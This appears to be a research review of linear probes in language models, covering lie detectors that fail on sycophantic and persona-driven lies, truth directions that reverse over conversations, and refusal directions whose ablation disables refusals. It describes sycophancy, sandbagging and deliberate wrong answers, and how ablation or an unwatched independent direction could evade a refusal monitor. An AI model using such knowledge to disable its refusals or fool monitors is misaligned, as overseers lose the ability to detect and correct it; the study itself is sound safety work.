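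They added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and maths questions, then asked again with a biography of the user (a mathematician with a PhD, say) and the user's preferred answer. They counted a switch to that answer as a lie. The honest cases used the same biographies and questions, but the model kept its answer. For "expectation-inverted" lies, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, then counted *true* statements as lies because these broke the expectation of dishonesty. Existing tests of insider trading, sandbagging and role-play brought the total to ten datasets.

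Linear probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the domain they were trained on. Probes for any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four, but scored about 0.55, barely above chance, on the two new kinds of lie. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. This score is below chance partly because the expectation-inverted dataset labels true statements as lies. The failure on sycophancy is stronger evidence against a general detector.

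A probe trained on all ten datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. It is tempting to conclude that the model has one general truth direction that the narrower probes missed. But a joint probe can work even if every domain has a direction of its own. Suppose ten domains have ten directions at right angles, with the two classes D = 10 standard deviations apart in each and equal noise in every direction. A probe along the sum of the ten directions has a cosine of 1/√10 with each of them, so its AUROC in every domain is

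Φ(10 / √20) = Φ(2.24) = 0.99.

On an eleventh domain with its own direction, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.50.

Azizian and colleagues similarly found that adding up separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all their data. The two studies therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found a direction that works on the domains in its training data, but neither shows that it will work on a new one. An earlier study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, is more encouraging, because probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly to other tasks.

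To separate general directions from specific ones, the spectrum researchers trained a probe on all domains, projected out its direction and repeated the process. This gave five perpendicular directions that each worked across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logic to 100% on insider trading. The researchers then also removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, and found further directions that worked well in one domain but were close to guessing in the others. Both ends of the proposed spectrum therefore exist, at least as directions a probe can read.

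The Mahalanobis cosine measures the angle between two probes, giving more weight to directions along which the activations vary more. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Nearly all the variation in the 8,192-dimensional activations lay in fewer than 100 dimensions, so the ordinary cosine mostly compares parts of the probes that barely affect their scores. But computing either cosine requires a probe for the new kind of lie, so an overseer cannot use them to predict transfer to a kind that nobody has labelled.

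Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, moved the representation of sycophancy further from those of the other kinds of truth. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on the factual, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 afterwards. Qwen models showed a similar change. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though they did not test whether the change in geometry causes the behaviour. A probe validated before post-training needs to be tested again afterwards.

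The general direction was also worse for changing answers than for reading them. The researchers steered a smaller Llama model on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to that of an incorrect one. Domain-specific directions raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average (a factor of 1.05), while the general direction lowered it by 0.07 (a factor of 0.93). These effects are small, and a test on factual questions favours directions learned from facts. Still, the result fits the idea that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, some of which are irrelevant to factual questions.

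### Whether the model believes otherwise

A lie contradicts something the speaker believes, so even a perfect truth direction would not show whether a model is lying. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that existing probes are unlikely to measure a model's beliefs even if it has them. In the journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models*, they reject arguments that language models cannot have beliefs and treat whether they do as an empirical question.

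Smith and colleagues say that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict what it does. This works well for a dog, because we know roughly what it wants and can infer its beliefs from its actions. We are unsure of both a chatbot's goals and its beliefs, and almost everything it does is talk. Its apparent beliefs also change easily with the prompt.

They give several cases in which a false statement may not be a lie. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just be acting on reflex. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they had trouble getting it to drop the claim, which suggests that the prompt had changed what it believed. And when a user told the Gemma model that a correct answer would help build a bioweapon, it often chose a wrong one, then immediately explained that it had done so on purpose, which a model trying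 to deceive the user would be unlikely to do.

The sycophantic answers above may not be lies either. A mathematician's preference for answer A, stated in the prompt, may be good evidence for A. If the model comes to believe A as a result, its new answer is sincere, and a truth probe is correct not to flag it.

One reply is to ask for better evidence of what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* accepts any of three kinds: the conversation clearly states the fact, the model gives the true answer when it is under no pressure to do otherwise, or the model could not have done well in training without learning the fact. Smith and colleagues object that a model that shows a belief in one context may not hold it in another, which is a problem for the second kind of evidence in particular.

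Cooney and colleagues instead looked for effects of the belief in tasks unlike the training examples, such as the French translations. Their gender-secret models acted on the belief in 60% of these tasks when built on one base model and 78% when built on a newer one, which is hard to explain as a reflex limited to questions about gender. They acknowledge that researchers can only include lies they already have some way to verify, so the test may leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.

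When a probe scores poorly, it is hard to tell whether the probe failed or the model lacked the relevant belief. For the model that underperforms at maths, *Telling FIBS* suggests that the AUROC was low, at 0.63, because the model did not believe it was underperforming. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, which supports this explanation. It is plausible, but researchers could use it to excuse almost any failure unless they verify the belief before they run the probe.

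A detector might still be useful without measuring belief. If its score rises when models misbehave, an auditor can use it to decide where to look. Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope" for lie detectors and consider it plausible. Their "strong hope" is that a detector could support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a probability of at least 95% that the model does not believe it has a particular goal. They conclude that current methods are far from supporting such claims.

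### Verdicts on the four claims

The *presence* claim still holds if it specifies the kinds of lie and the model. For most of the kinds tested, a linear probe trained on examples of that kind separates lies from honest statements well, and one probe can detect many kinds if its training data includes them.

The *use* claim should be limited to factual truth, where Marks and Tegmark's interventions changed how a model treated statements. None of these studies shows that a model's decision to deceive depends on one general direction.

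The *selectivity* claim does not hold in general. Steering along the general truth direction made a model slightly worse at preferring correct answers. Goldowsky-Dill's probe also responds to things other than deception. It often flags fiction, and in one test it flagged a truthful reply from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, perhaps because the role called for a lie.

The *absence* claim fails too. On the trained lies, Goldowsky-Dill's design had a balanced accuracy of 0.52. If it flagged 1% of honest replies, as intended, it would catch only 5% of lies. If a reply had a 10% chance of being a lie, the absence of a flag would lower that chance to 9.6%. The follow-up probe, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65, would lower it to 7.2% at the same false-positive rate. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) points out that even a perfect lie detector would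 miss deception that involves no lie.

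## Lie detectors when the conversation or the role changes

An overseer may have to take a probe that was fitted on short, plain questions and use it late in a long conversation, or while the model is playing a character. Constancy then requires the probe to give a statement the same reading whatever text comes before it. Truth directions often fail this requirement, but some of the failures come from how researchers trained their probes, and a better linear probe can avoid those.

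### A factuality direction over a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality direction on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and the correct answer to half of them was yes. They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" as its answer and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. They then used logistic regression on 90% of the questions to find the direction.

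To follow the direction over a conversation, they used a margin score. If φ is the regression's score for an answer, then

margin = Σ [φ(factual answer) − φ(false answer)],

summed over the questions. A question whose factual answer scores 3 and whose false answer scores −2 adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative total means that, on balance, the probe scores false answers above factual ones. If a conversation raises both scores equally, the margin stays the same, so it reveals reversals but not a shift in the zero point.

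In the simplest test, a user tells the model that it is "opposite day" and to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. Two example questions with wrong answers follow. The margin on held-out questions shrank after the instruction and turned negative after the examples, while the model's own accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%. A direction for ethical answers, fitted in the same way, also reversed.

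The regression may have fitted the answer that the instructions call for, as some truth probes do, so this result doesn't prove that the model's representation of truth had reversed. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the training questions, still labelled according to the facts, and refitted the direction. They used this more robust direction in later experiments.

### Replayed conversations

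Next, the researchers replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness. In the other, the AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. They measured the margin throughout each conversation, on general questions and on questions about the conversation's topic.

The margin on general questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin on topic questions became negative in both conversations. Gemma's own answers followed the same pattern:

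| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The probe therefore reversed on the topics where the model had started to give wrong answers, which is where an overseer most needs it. (The consciousness result counts "no" as the factual answer to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", which is open to dispute. The chakra questions are less ambiguous.)

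A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had much the same effect as the replayed one. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier statements partly undid the reversal in the chakra conversation.

Science-fiction stories that the model appeared to have written at a user's request had a much weaker effect, even when they were about a language model becoming conscious. The reversal was also somewhat weaker in the smaller 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change.

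The effect of steering can reverse too. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a different direction, fitted at the token before the answer. Adding it in an empty context made "yes" more likely. Adding it after the chakra conversation made "no" more likely, while adding it after the consciousness conversation still made "yes" more likely. A steering vector that passes its tests in one long conversation can therefore fail in another.

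Representations of some other concepts stay more constant. *Don't Ask* (2026) examines probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models. In all 32 combinations of model and concept, the probes still separated models instructed to be at opposite extremes on turns 2 to 10 of a conversation, and the separation was statistically significant in 31. The average gap shrank for two concepts, from 3.2 to 2.4 standard deviations for interest and from 2.5 to 1.9 for impulsivity.

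### True and false answers in the same role

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. The 15 personas include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The researchers asked each of three models 1,486 yes/no questions, once in persona and once as the ordinary assistant, for a total of 8,916 responses. They counted a response as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an assistant, even if it suited the character, because the user is misinformed either way.

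The obvious test is to score each response under the prompt that produced it. But then every false response follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt, so a probe that only detects the persona would get a perfect score. It is fairer to place both responses under the persona prompt, so that only the responses differ. As a control, the researchers also placed both under the assistant prompt. The AUROCs for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B were:

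| Probe | Each response under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Both under the assistant prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's design | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| "Did you lie?" follow-up | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Simple facts, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
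| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The follow-up probe from Cooney and colleagues fell from 0.90 to 0.33 under the persona prompt. The model hadn't written one of the responses in that context, but that alone doesn't explain the drop, because the same was true in the control with the assistant prompt, where the probe scored 0.99.

The compliance test in the last column checks whether a probe's score reflects obedience rather than truth. The model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. On Llama, all but one of the nine probes tested (eight earlier probes and a chat version of one of them) scored below 0.5, meaning that they tended to rank the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one. The exception scored 0.96 here but only 0.20 when each response was under its own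 prompt.

The new probe is also linear. Its training data include simple true and false statements, and questions where the model is instructed to answer wrongly. For example, the model is told to answer "No" to everything and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data include both "Yes" and "No" replies, labelled by whether they are factually correct, so the probe can't learn to detect obedience instead of truth.

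These extra examples account for only part of the improvement. The original simple-facts probe scored 0.61 with both responses under the persona prompt. Reading the activation at the end of the model's turn, instead of at the last token of the statement, raised this to 0.90. With the chat format it was 0.89, and the instruction-defying examples then raised it to 0.98. They made a much larger difference on the compliance test, raising the score from 0.11 to 1.00.

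The compliance test does not reliably predict which probes fail under a persona. Two of the earlier probes in the table failed it badly, but their scores barely changed under the persona prompt. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe scored at least 0.99 on the compliance test and two similar tests, but only 0.17 with both responses under the persona prompt. The researchers conclude that other confounding concepts probably remain. Their own probe averaged at least 0.90 on all three models but scored only 0.69 for a British wizard persona on Gemma 3, perhaps because facts about well-known fictional worlds are entangled with facts about the real one.

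### Confounded directions and moving directions

When a probe fails in a new context, the model's truth direction may have moved, or the probe may have been measuring a correlated concept, such as obedience, all along. The second problem comes from the training data, and the fix is to add examples that separate truth from the other concept. The improved probe can still be linear, but in that case the claim that the original direction represented truth was wrong.

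*The Truth Was Never Gone* gives an example of a confounded probe. A prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model must tell an ally that value and a rival the opposite. In a Gemma model that lied to every rival, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value on conversations with rivals. The required answer is always the opposite of the true value in those conversations, so the same probe has an AUROC of 0.994 for the required answer. Its low score therefore need not mean that the model's representation of the truth reversed. A linear probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 for the true value.

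The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have read a copy of the value stated in the prompt. But the information was present in linear form, so the first probe's failure was not evidence that the model had hidden or lost it.

Training a probe on two contexts together doesn't always show which explanation is right. If a conversation makes true and false statements swap places, no fixed linear probe can work in both contexts. But if it rotates the truth direction by only 90 degrees, a joint probe can still succeed by summing the two directions, as it can with different kinds of lie. Testing the probe on a third context that was left out of training helps distinguish this case from confounding.

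The new persona probe's training data contained no personas, so the persona prompt is a test of this kind, and the probe passes it. On Gemma 4, it scored 0.99 under that prompt, while the earlier simple-facts probe scored 0.22. This is good evidence that the earlier probe failed on Gemma 4 largely because of its training data.

Refitting a probe in each context can also make a representation appear to move. Another experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 system prompts. Probes refitted for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.08 to 1.00 on conversations with rivals, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.00. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals the refitted probe scored 0.08 and the fixed probe scored 0.99. The fixed probe isn't always better, though. When the model had to work out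 the value instead of reading it, a fixed probe from the original game fell to 0.28, while refitted probes reached 1.00.

There is also evidence that the truth direction itself moves. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) avoided fitted probes by subtracting the activation for a false response to a statement from the activation for a true one. They did this in four models, with and without a relevant passage before the statement. The two resulting vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest in direction in the middle layers, but the angle between them never reached zero. The angle was larger when the passage contradicted the model's prior knowledge than when it agreed with it. Each vector also contains any other difference between the two responses, so the angle may overstate how far the truth direction moved.

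A question before the statement can have a similar effect. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain statements and on the same statements after "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular in some layers, and the plain-statement probes were much less accurate in some layers when the question came first. Different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions, so random fitting error probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

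### Whether the model is playing a role

During the conversations, the truth direction still separated true from false answers to general questions, such as those about sound in a vacuum, but its classification of answers about chakras reversed. These results don't fit a simple rotation of the truth direction, because reversing the whole direction would have reversed the general questions too.

Confounding could explain this. The refit with opposite-day examples separates truth from obedience to one explicit instruction, but not from what the speaker would say. In an ordinary prompt, the truth and what the speaker would say nearly always agree. After the chakra conversation, they still agree about general science but disagree about chakras, so a probe that tracks what the speaker would say would produce the observed pattern. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probes only on general questions.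 Training a probe on questions about each conversation's topic, across several conversations, and testing it on a new conversation would show whether better data could fix the failure.

They favour a related reading, in which the model is playing a role and its representations change to suit that role. The swings during the argument and the weak effect of stories both fit this. On this reading, the representation may be correct for the role. A character who believes in chakras isn't lying when it says they have power, so a lie detector that measures what is true for the current speaker is correct not to flag the statement.

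Another test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* bears on this reading. It has the model play Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so. A probe that tracked Nora's beliefs would rank 13 above the true answer. On Llama, four of the nine earlier probes scored at least 0.99, meaning they almost always ranked the true answer higher. A one-line description may be too weak to make a model take on a belief, but the result shows that truth probes don't automatically track a character's beliefs.

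Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also found that role-play leaves most of the model's factual representation in place. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters and measured how its probe scores changed for falsehoods those characters would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". Fine-tuning the model on a character's answers raised the scores of these falsehoods by only 0.05, on a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. When challenged, the model defended the falsehoods 14% of the time.

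Other kinds of training had larger effects:

| Training | Average rise in probe score | Falsehoods defended when challenged | Cosine with the original truth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 0.82 |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 0.40 |
| Narrow harmful training that causes broad misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 0.58 |

(The last row measures different falsehoods, and its score rises because of statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities.) Training can thus rotate the direction itself and change where particular statements fall along it.

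It is unclear why Gemma's readings reversed in conversation while Llama's barely moved under a persona. The placement of the statements may not explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues put them in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read the model's own answers, but Sturgeon and colleagues' Llama results hardly changed when they moved the statements into the model's turn. Another difference is that the replayed conversations had the model assert the claims at issue, while a persona only implies them.

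If the probe's direction tracks what is true for the model's current role, a probe that flags nothing shows at most that the model is staying in character. An overseer who wants to protect users from false statements needs to know what the default assistant believes. The new persona probe can still read this belief linearly while the model says the opposite, at least within a single exchange. This has not yet been tested in long conversations.

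### Tests to add to an audit

1. *Put true and false answers under the same prompt.* Repeat this for each role the claim covers, so that the probe can't get a good score by recognising the prompt.

2. *Make truth disagree with its usual companions.* Include cases where the true answer breaks an instruction, is less likely than the false one, or contradicts the character's beliefs. Anyone can write these by inserting true and false replies to known questions, without first catching the model in a lie.

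3. *Replay long conversations and ask known questions at several turns.* Some must concern the topic under discussion, because general questions can stay stable while those reverse. Report the error rates at the original threshold as well as the margin.

4. *Add irrelevant text as a control.* Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that unrelated text can change a probe's reading of a statement. A change after a conversation is evidence about its content only if it is larger than the change after irrelevant text of the same length.

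5. *Compare a fixed probe with refitted ones on the same examples.* If only the refitted probes reverse, the apparent movement may come from the fitting.

6. *Leave out whole contexts.* Train one linear probe on several roles and conversations, then test it on a role and a conversation that it has never seen.

7. *Repeat any steering test late in a conversation.* Check that the push still changes the answer in the intended direction, using more than one topic.

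## Refusal directions and what removing one shows

The lie detectors above mostly read a direction without changing anything. In studies of refusal, researchers have also removed a direction and recorded what the model does afterward, which is better evidence about what the model uses. Refusal means declining a request, usually because safety training taught the model to treat such requests as harmful.

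In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a direction by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction from the activations stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones.

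People have drawn five conclusions from this result:

- One direction is enough to disable refusal.
- Refusal *is* one direction.
- Ablating the direction leaves everything else intact.
- Watching or guarding the direction protects the model.
- A model that complies with a harmful request no longer recognises the harm.

Only the first is close to what Arditi and colleagues measured. They called their work an existence proof and left open what the direction represents.

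### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for further directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. A direction counted if ablating it stopped refusals without changing answers to harmless requests, and if adding more of it made refusals more likely. They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every vector

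r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. The b's are perpendicular vectors of length one. In two dimensions a cone of this kind is a quarter of the plane, and in three it is the corner of a box. Negative multiples are excluded because they could cancel the effect of the positive ones.

The search found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested. To check a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it and ablated each one separately. Ablating the weakest of these directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and the decline began at fewer dimensions in small models than in large ones. The figure of five therefore depends on how weak a direction can be and still count.

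Several directions can each disable refusal, so in that sense refusal is not one direction. But the model might still combine several inputs into one decision. Suppose a model refuses whenever x₁ + x₂ > 3, and a harmful request produces the activation (2, 2), with a sum of 4. Ablating either coordinate lowers the sum to 2, and the model complies. Ablating any direction between the two axes also brings the sum down to 2 or less, so the whole quarter-plane is a refusal cone. Ablating (1, −1), which lies outside the cone, has no effect. The decision still depends only on the sum, which is the activation's dot product with a single direction, (1, 1).

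The example suggests that extra refusal directions make a model easier to break when ablating any one of them is enough to stop refusal, because each is another place to break the mechanism. If the directions were backups for each other, so that the model refused whenever *either* coordinate exceeded 1, ablating one would leave the other to trigger the refusal.

### Right angles without independence

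Ablating a direction can change an activation's component along a perpendicular one, because later layers mix the two. Suppose an activation has a component of 1 along a direction r and 2 along a perpendicular direction v, and the next layer adds half of the v component to the r component. The r component normally rises to 2, but ablating v first keeps it at 1.

Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real models. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual difference of means, then ablated each of the two in turn. Each ablation weakened the other direction in later layers. They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it over a set of layers if, at every layer,

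- cos(x, λ) is the same whether or not μ is ablated, and
- cos(x, μ) is the same whether or not λ is ablated.

Here x is the activation at that layer. The standard compares readings at every layer, so it detects effects that pass through the nonlinear parts of the network.

A search that penalised violations of this standard still found several refusal directions. Ablating each one disabled refusal significantly more often than ablating a random vector, although the directions found later were less effective. In the smallest Gemma model, ablating several together worked better than ablating one.

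Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms control refusal. Their evidence supports independent inputs more clearly than independent decisions. In the example with x₁ + x₂, neither coordinate affects the size of the other, and ablating both lowers the sum further than ablating one, even though there is only one decision. They also acknowledge that they optimised all their directions for the same outputs, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms, and that other regions may remain undiscovered.

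### Eleven reasons to refuse

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as missing information in a question or a task beyond their abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories in three models with roughly seven to nine billion parameters. The categories included hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions and "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person.

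In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between the directions for two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions from repeated fits within a category had average cosines above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories. Subject matter may explain some of them, since requests for hate speech differ from harmless requests in topic as well as in how the model responds.

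However, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. With the crime direction, Gemma refused 98% of the prompts it should refuse and 66% of the benign ones. With the humanizing direction, added at twice the strength, it refused 100% and 66%, respectively. No direction offered a clearly better trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

The wording of the refusals did change with the steering direction. Steering Gemma along the humanizing direction produced refusals that all cited its limits as a machine, while 88% of its refusals under the crime direction appealed to safety or ethics. In Llama 3, even the humanizing direction most often produced appeals to safety or ethics.

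The directions were much less interchangeable when ablated. Joad and colleagues report that ablating a safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in the non-safety categories. They also tested every direction on one pool of prompts from all 11 categories, measuring the share of refusals that each ablation removed:

| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
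|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Humanizing requests | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The figures for the general safety direction are hard to reconcile with the other test, where safety refusals nearly disappeared, because about two-thirds of the pool were content-policy prompts. How much refusal remains is therefore uncertain. But both tests show that removing a direction from one category can leave refusals in another intact, and the pool results show that removing a single mixed direction can still eliminate most of them.

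### How many directions can act as one control

A simple model explains why the directions are interchangeable when added but not when ablated. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part c and a part of its own:

category 1: c + u₁  
category 2: c + u₂

and so on up to category 11, where c and all the u's are perpendicular and have length one. Any two of these directions have a cosine of 1/2, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found. Suppose also that the decision to refuse depends only on c, while the u's affect how the model words the refusal.

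Scaling one of these directions to length one and adding it at strength 1 moves the activation by 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 along c, whichever category the direction came from. All 11 directions therefore raise the refusal rate equally and differ only in the style of refusal they produce.

Now take a category 2 request whose activation is c + u₂. Ablating category 2's own direction removes all of it. Ablating category 1's direction instead leaves

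½c + u₂ − ½u₁,

so half of the shared signal survives, and the model may still refuse. The average of all 11 directions is m = c + (u₁ + … + u₁₁)/11. Its dot product with the activation is 12/11, which is also its squared length, so ablation subtracts exactly m and removes c completely.

Real networks have unequal angles and strengths, so the model doesn't describe them exactly, but its main properties fit the data. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to compare the categories and found a core of features common to all 11 and others specific to particular topics or styles of refusal.

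### What else the ablation changes

The claim that ablation affects *only* refusal is a selectivity claim, and benchmark results count against it. Ablating the usual direction has little effect on most standard tests, but it lowers scores on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Wollschläger and colleagues compared the difference of means with a direction from their own search:

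| Model | No ablation | Difference of means ablated | Searched direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

Across seven models, the searched direction reduced the drop in TruthfulQA score by 40% on average, so much of the drop came from the choice of direction rather than from losing refusal. All seven models still lost between 1.8 and 4.4 points. Losing refusal may explain some of this remaining drop, because TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, where caution can help a model avoid a false answer.

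There is better evidence for a narrower selectivity claim, that removing the refusal direction spares moral judgment. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ablated the refusal direction in OLMo-3, an open seven-billion-parameter model. The refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while the model's performance at judging right and wrong hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). A linear probe could still read moral content from the activations with perfect accuracy. These results support the claim in one model, but they don't rule out side effects that weren't measured.

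### Harmfulness and refusal

The standard method for finding a refusal direction compares harmful requests, which the model usually refuses, with harmless ones, which it usually answers. Harmfulness and refusal vary together in this data, so the resulting direction could represent either one or a mix of both. Truth probes have the same problem when the instructions always call for the true answer.

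Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by examining harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. At one point in the model's processing, these requests grouped with others according to whether they were harmful. At a later point, they grouped according to whether the model refused them. The researchers extracted a harmfulness direction from the first point and a refusal direction from the second.

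Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't show how the two differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

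A reader of the forum post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mainly brings out the words models use to refuse. The direction may therefore simply make "No" more likely, in which case the unchanged reply does not show that the model's judgment of harm stayed the same. The test is still good evidence that the two directions differ, because they pushed the reply opposite ways.

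Data from Joad and colleagues also suggest that the usual refusal direction represents more than refusal. They computed a second direction from benign prompts alone, comparing those the model wrongly refused with those it answered. If the usual direction represented only refusal, the two directions should be nearly the same, but their cosine was about 0.10. The model rarely refuses benign prompts, and repeated fits of the second direction agreed less well than repeated fits of the usual one (0.77 against 0.92), but that much noise would not reduce a close match to 0.10.

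*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual model. The cosine between the model's harm direction and the change in activations that accompanied refusal never exceeded 0.10 in magnitude. The harm signal was clearest in the middle of the network, while the change in activations grew towards the end.

Refusal seems to depend on harmfulness differently in different models. Reblitz-Richardson swapped progressively larger parts of OLMo-3's moral representation between the requests in 42 matched pairs. Larger swaps changed the model's moral judgments more, but they changed refusal little more than swapping a single harm direction did. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral representation. In a smaller comparison across model families, Llama's refusals drew on broader moral content, and GPT-OSS's reasoning before it answered could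 switch it from complying to refusing or the reverse.

Since the refusal and harmfulness signals are separable, a model can comply with a harmful request while its activations still carry information about the harm. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. They also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions hardly changed the harmfulness signal. Compliance is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost this information. A probe alone can't show whether the model "recognises" harm in any richer sense.

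### Languages in which refusal fails

Refusal also fails without tampering when people write in languages that are rare in the training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in low-resource languages such as Swahili and Khmer.

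The models might answer harmful requests in Khmer because they cannot tell that the requests are harmful. To test this, the researchers computed a difference of means between harmful and harmless requests in the high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the other languages. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the models refused few harmful requests. A direction that tracked only refusal could hardly separate harmful from harmless requests when the models answered nearly all of them, so this direction must carry some information about harm or something correlated with it.

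The title overstates the result, because the representation did change. Harmful requests in low-resource languages received lower scores, which made them less likely to reach the range associated with refusal. The direction still ranks requests well, but its zero point has moved, which is a failure of constancy. The paper's abstract concludes only that a complete absence of harmfulness information cannot explain many of the failures.

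Aziz and colleagues then built a repair that uses a classifier to label each request harmful or harmless, with a threshold set from 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The system adds the harmfulness direction for requests labeled harmful and ablates it for the rest. Across the six low-resource languages, this raised the average gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from 34 to 54.5 percentage points.

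The remaining failures had different causes in different models. Of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered, the classifier had labelled 94% harmless. Of those that Qwen still answered, it had correctly labelled 68% harmful, but adding the direction did not make the model refuse. A better threshold would fix most of Gemma's failures but few of Qwen's. The Qwen result also shows that the direction is unreliable even for switching refusal on.

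### Watching or guarding the known direction

A monitor could track a refusal direction and raise an alarm if its signal disappears. But if two refusal directions are representationally independent, ablating one can disable refusal while barely changing the reading along the other, so a monitor on the second would not raise an alarm.

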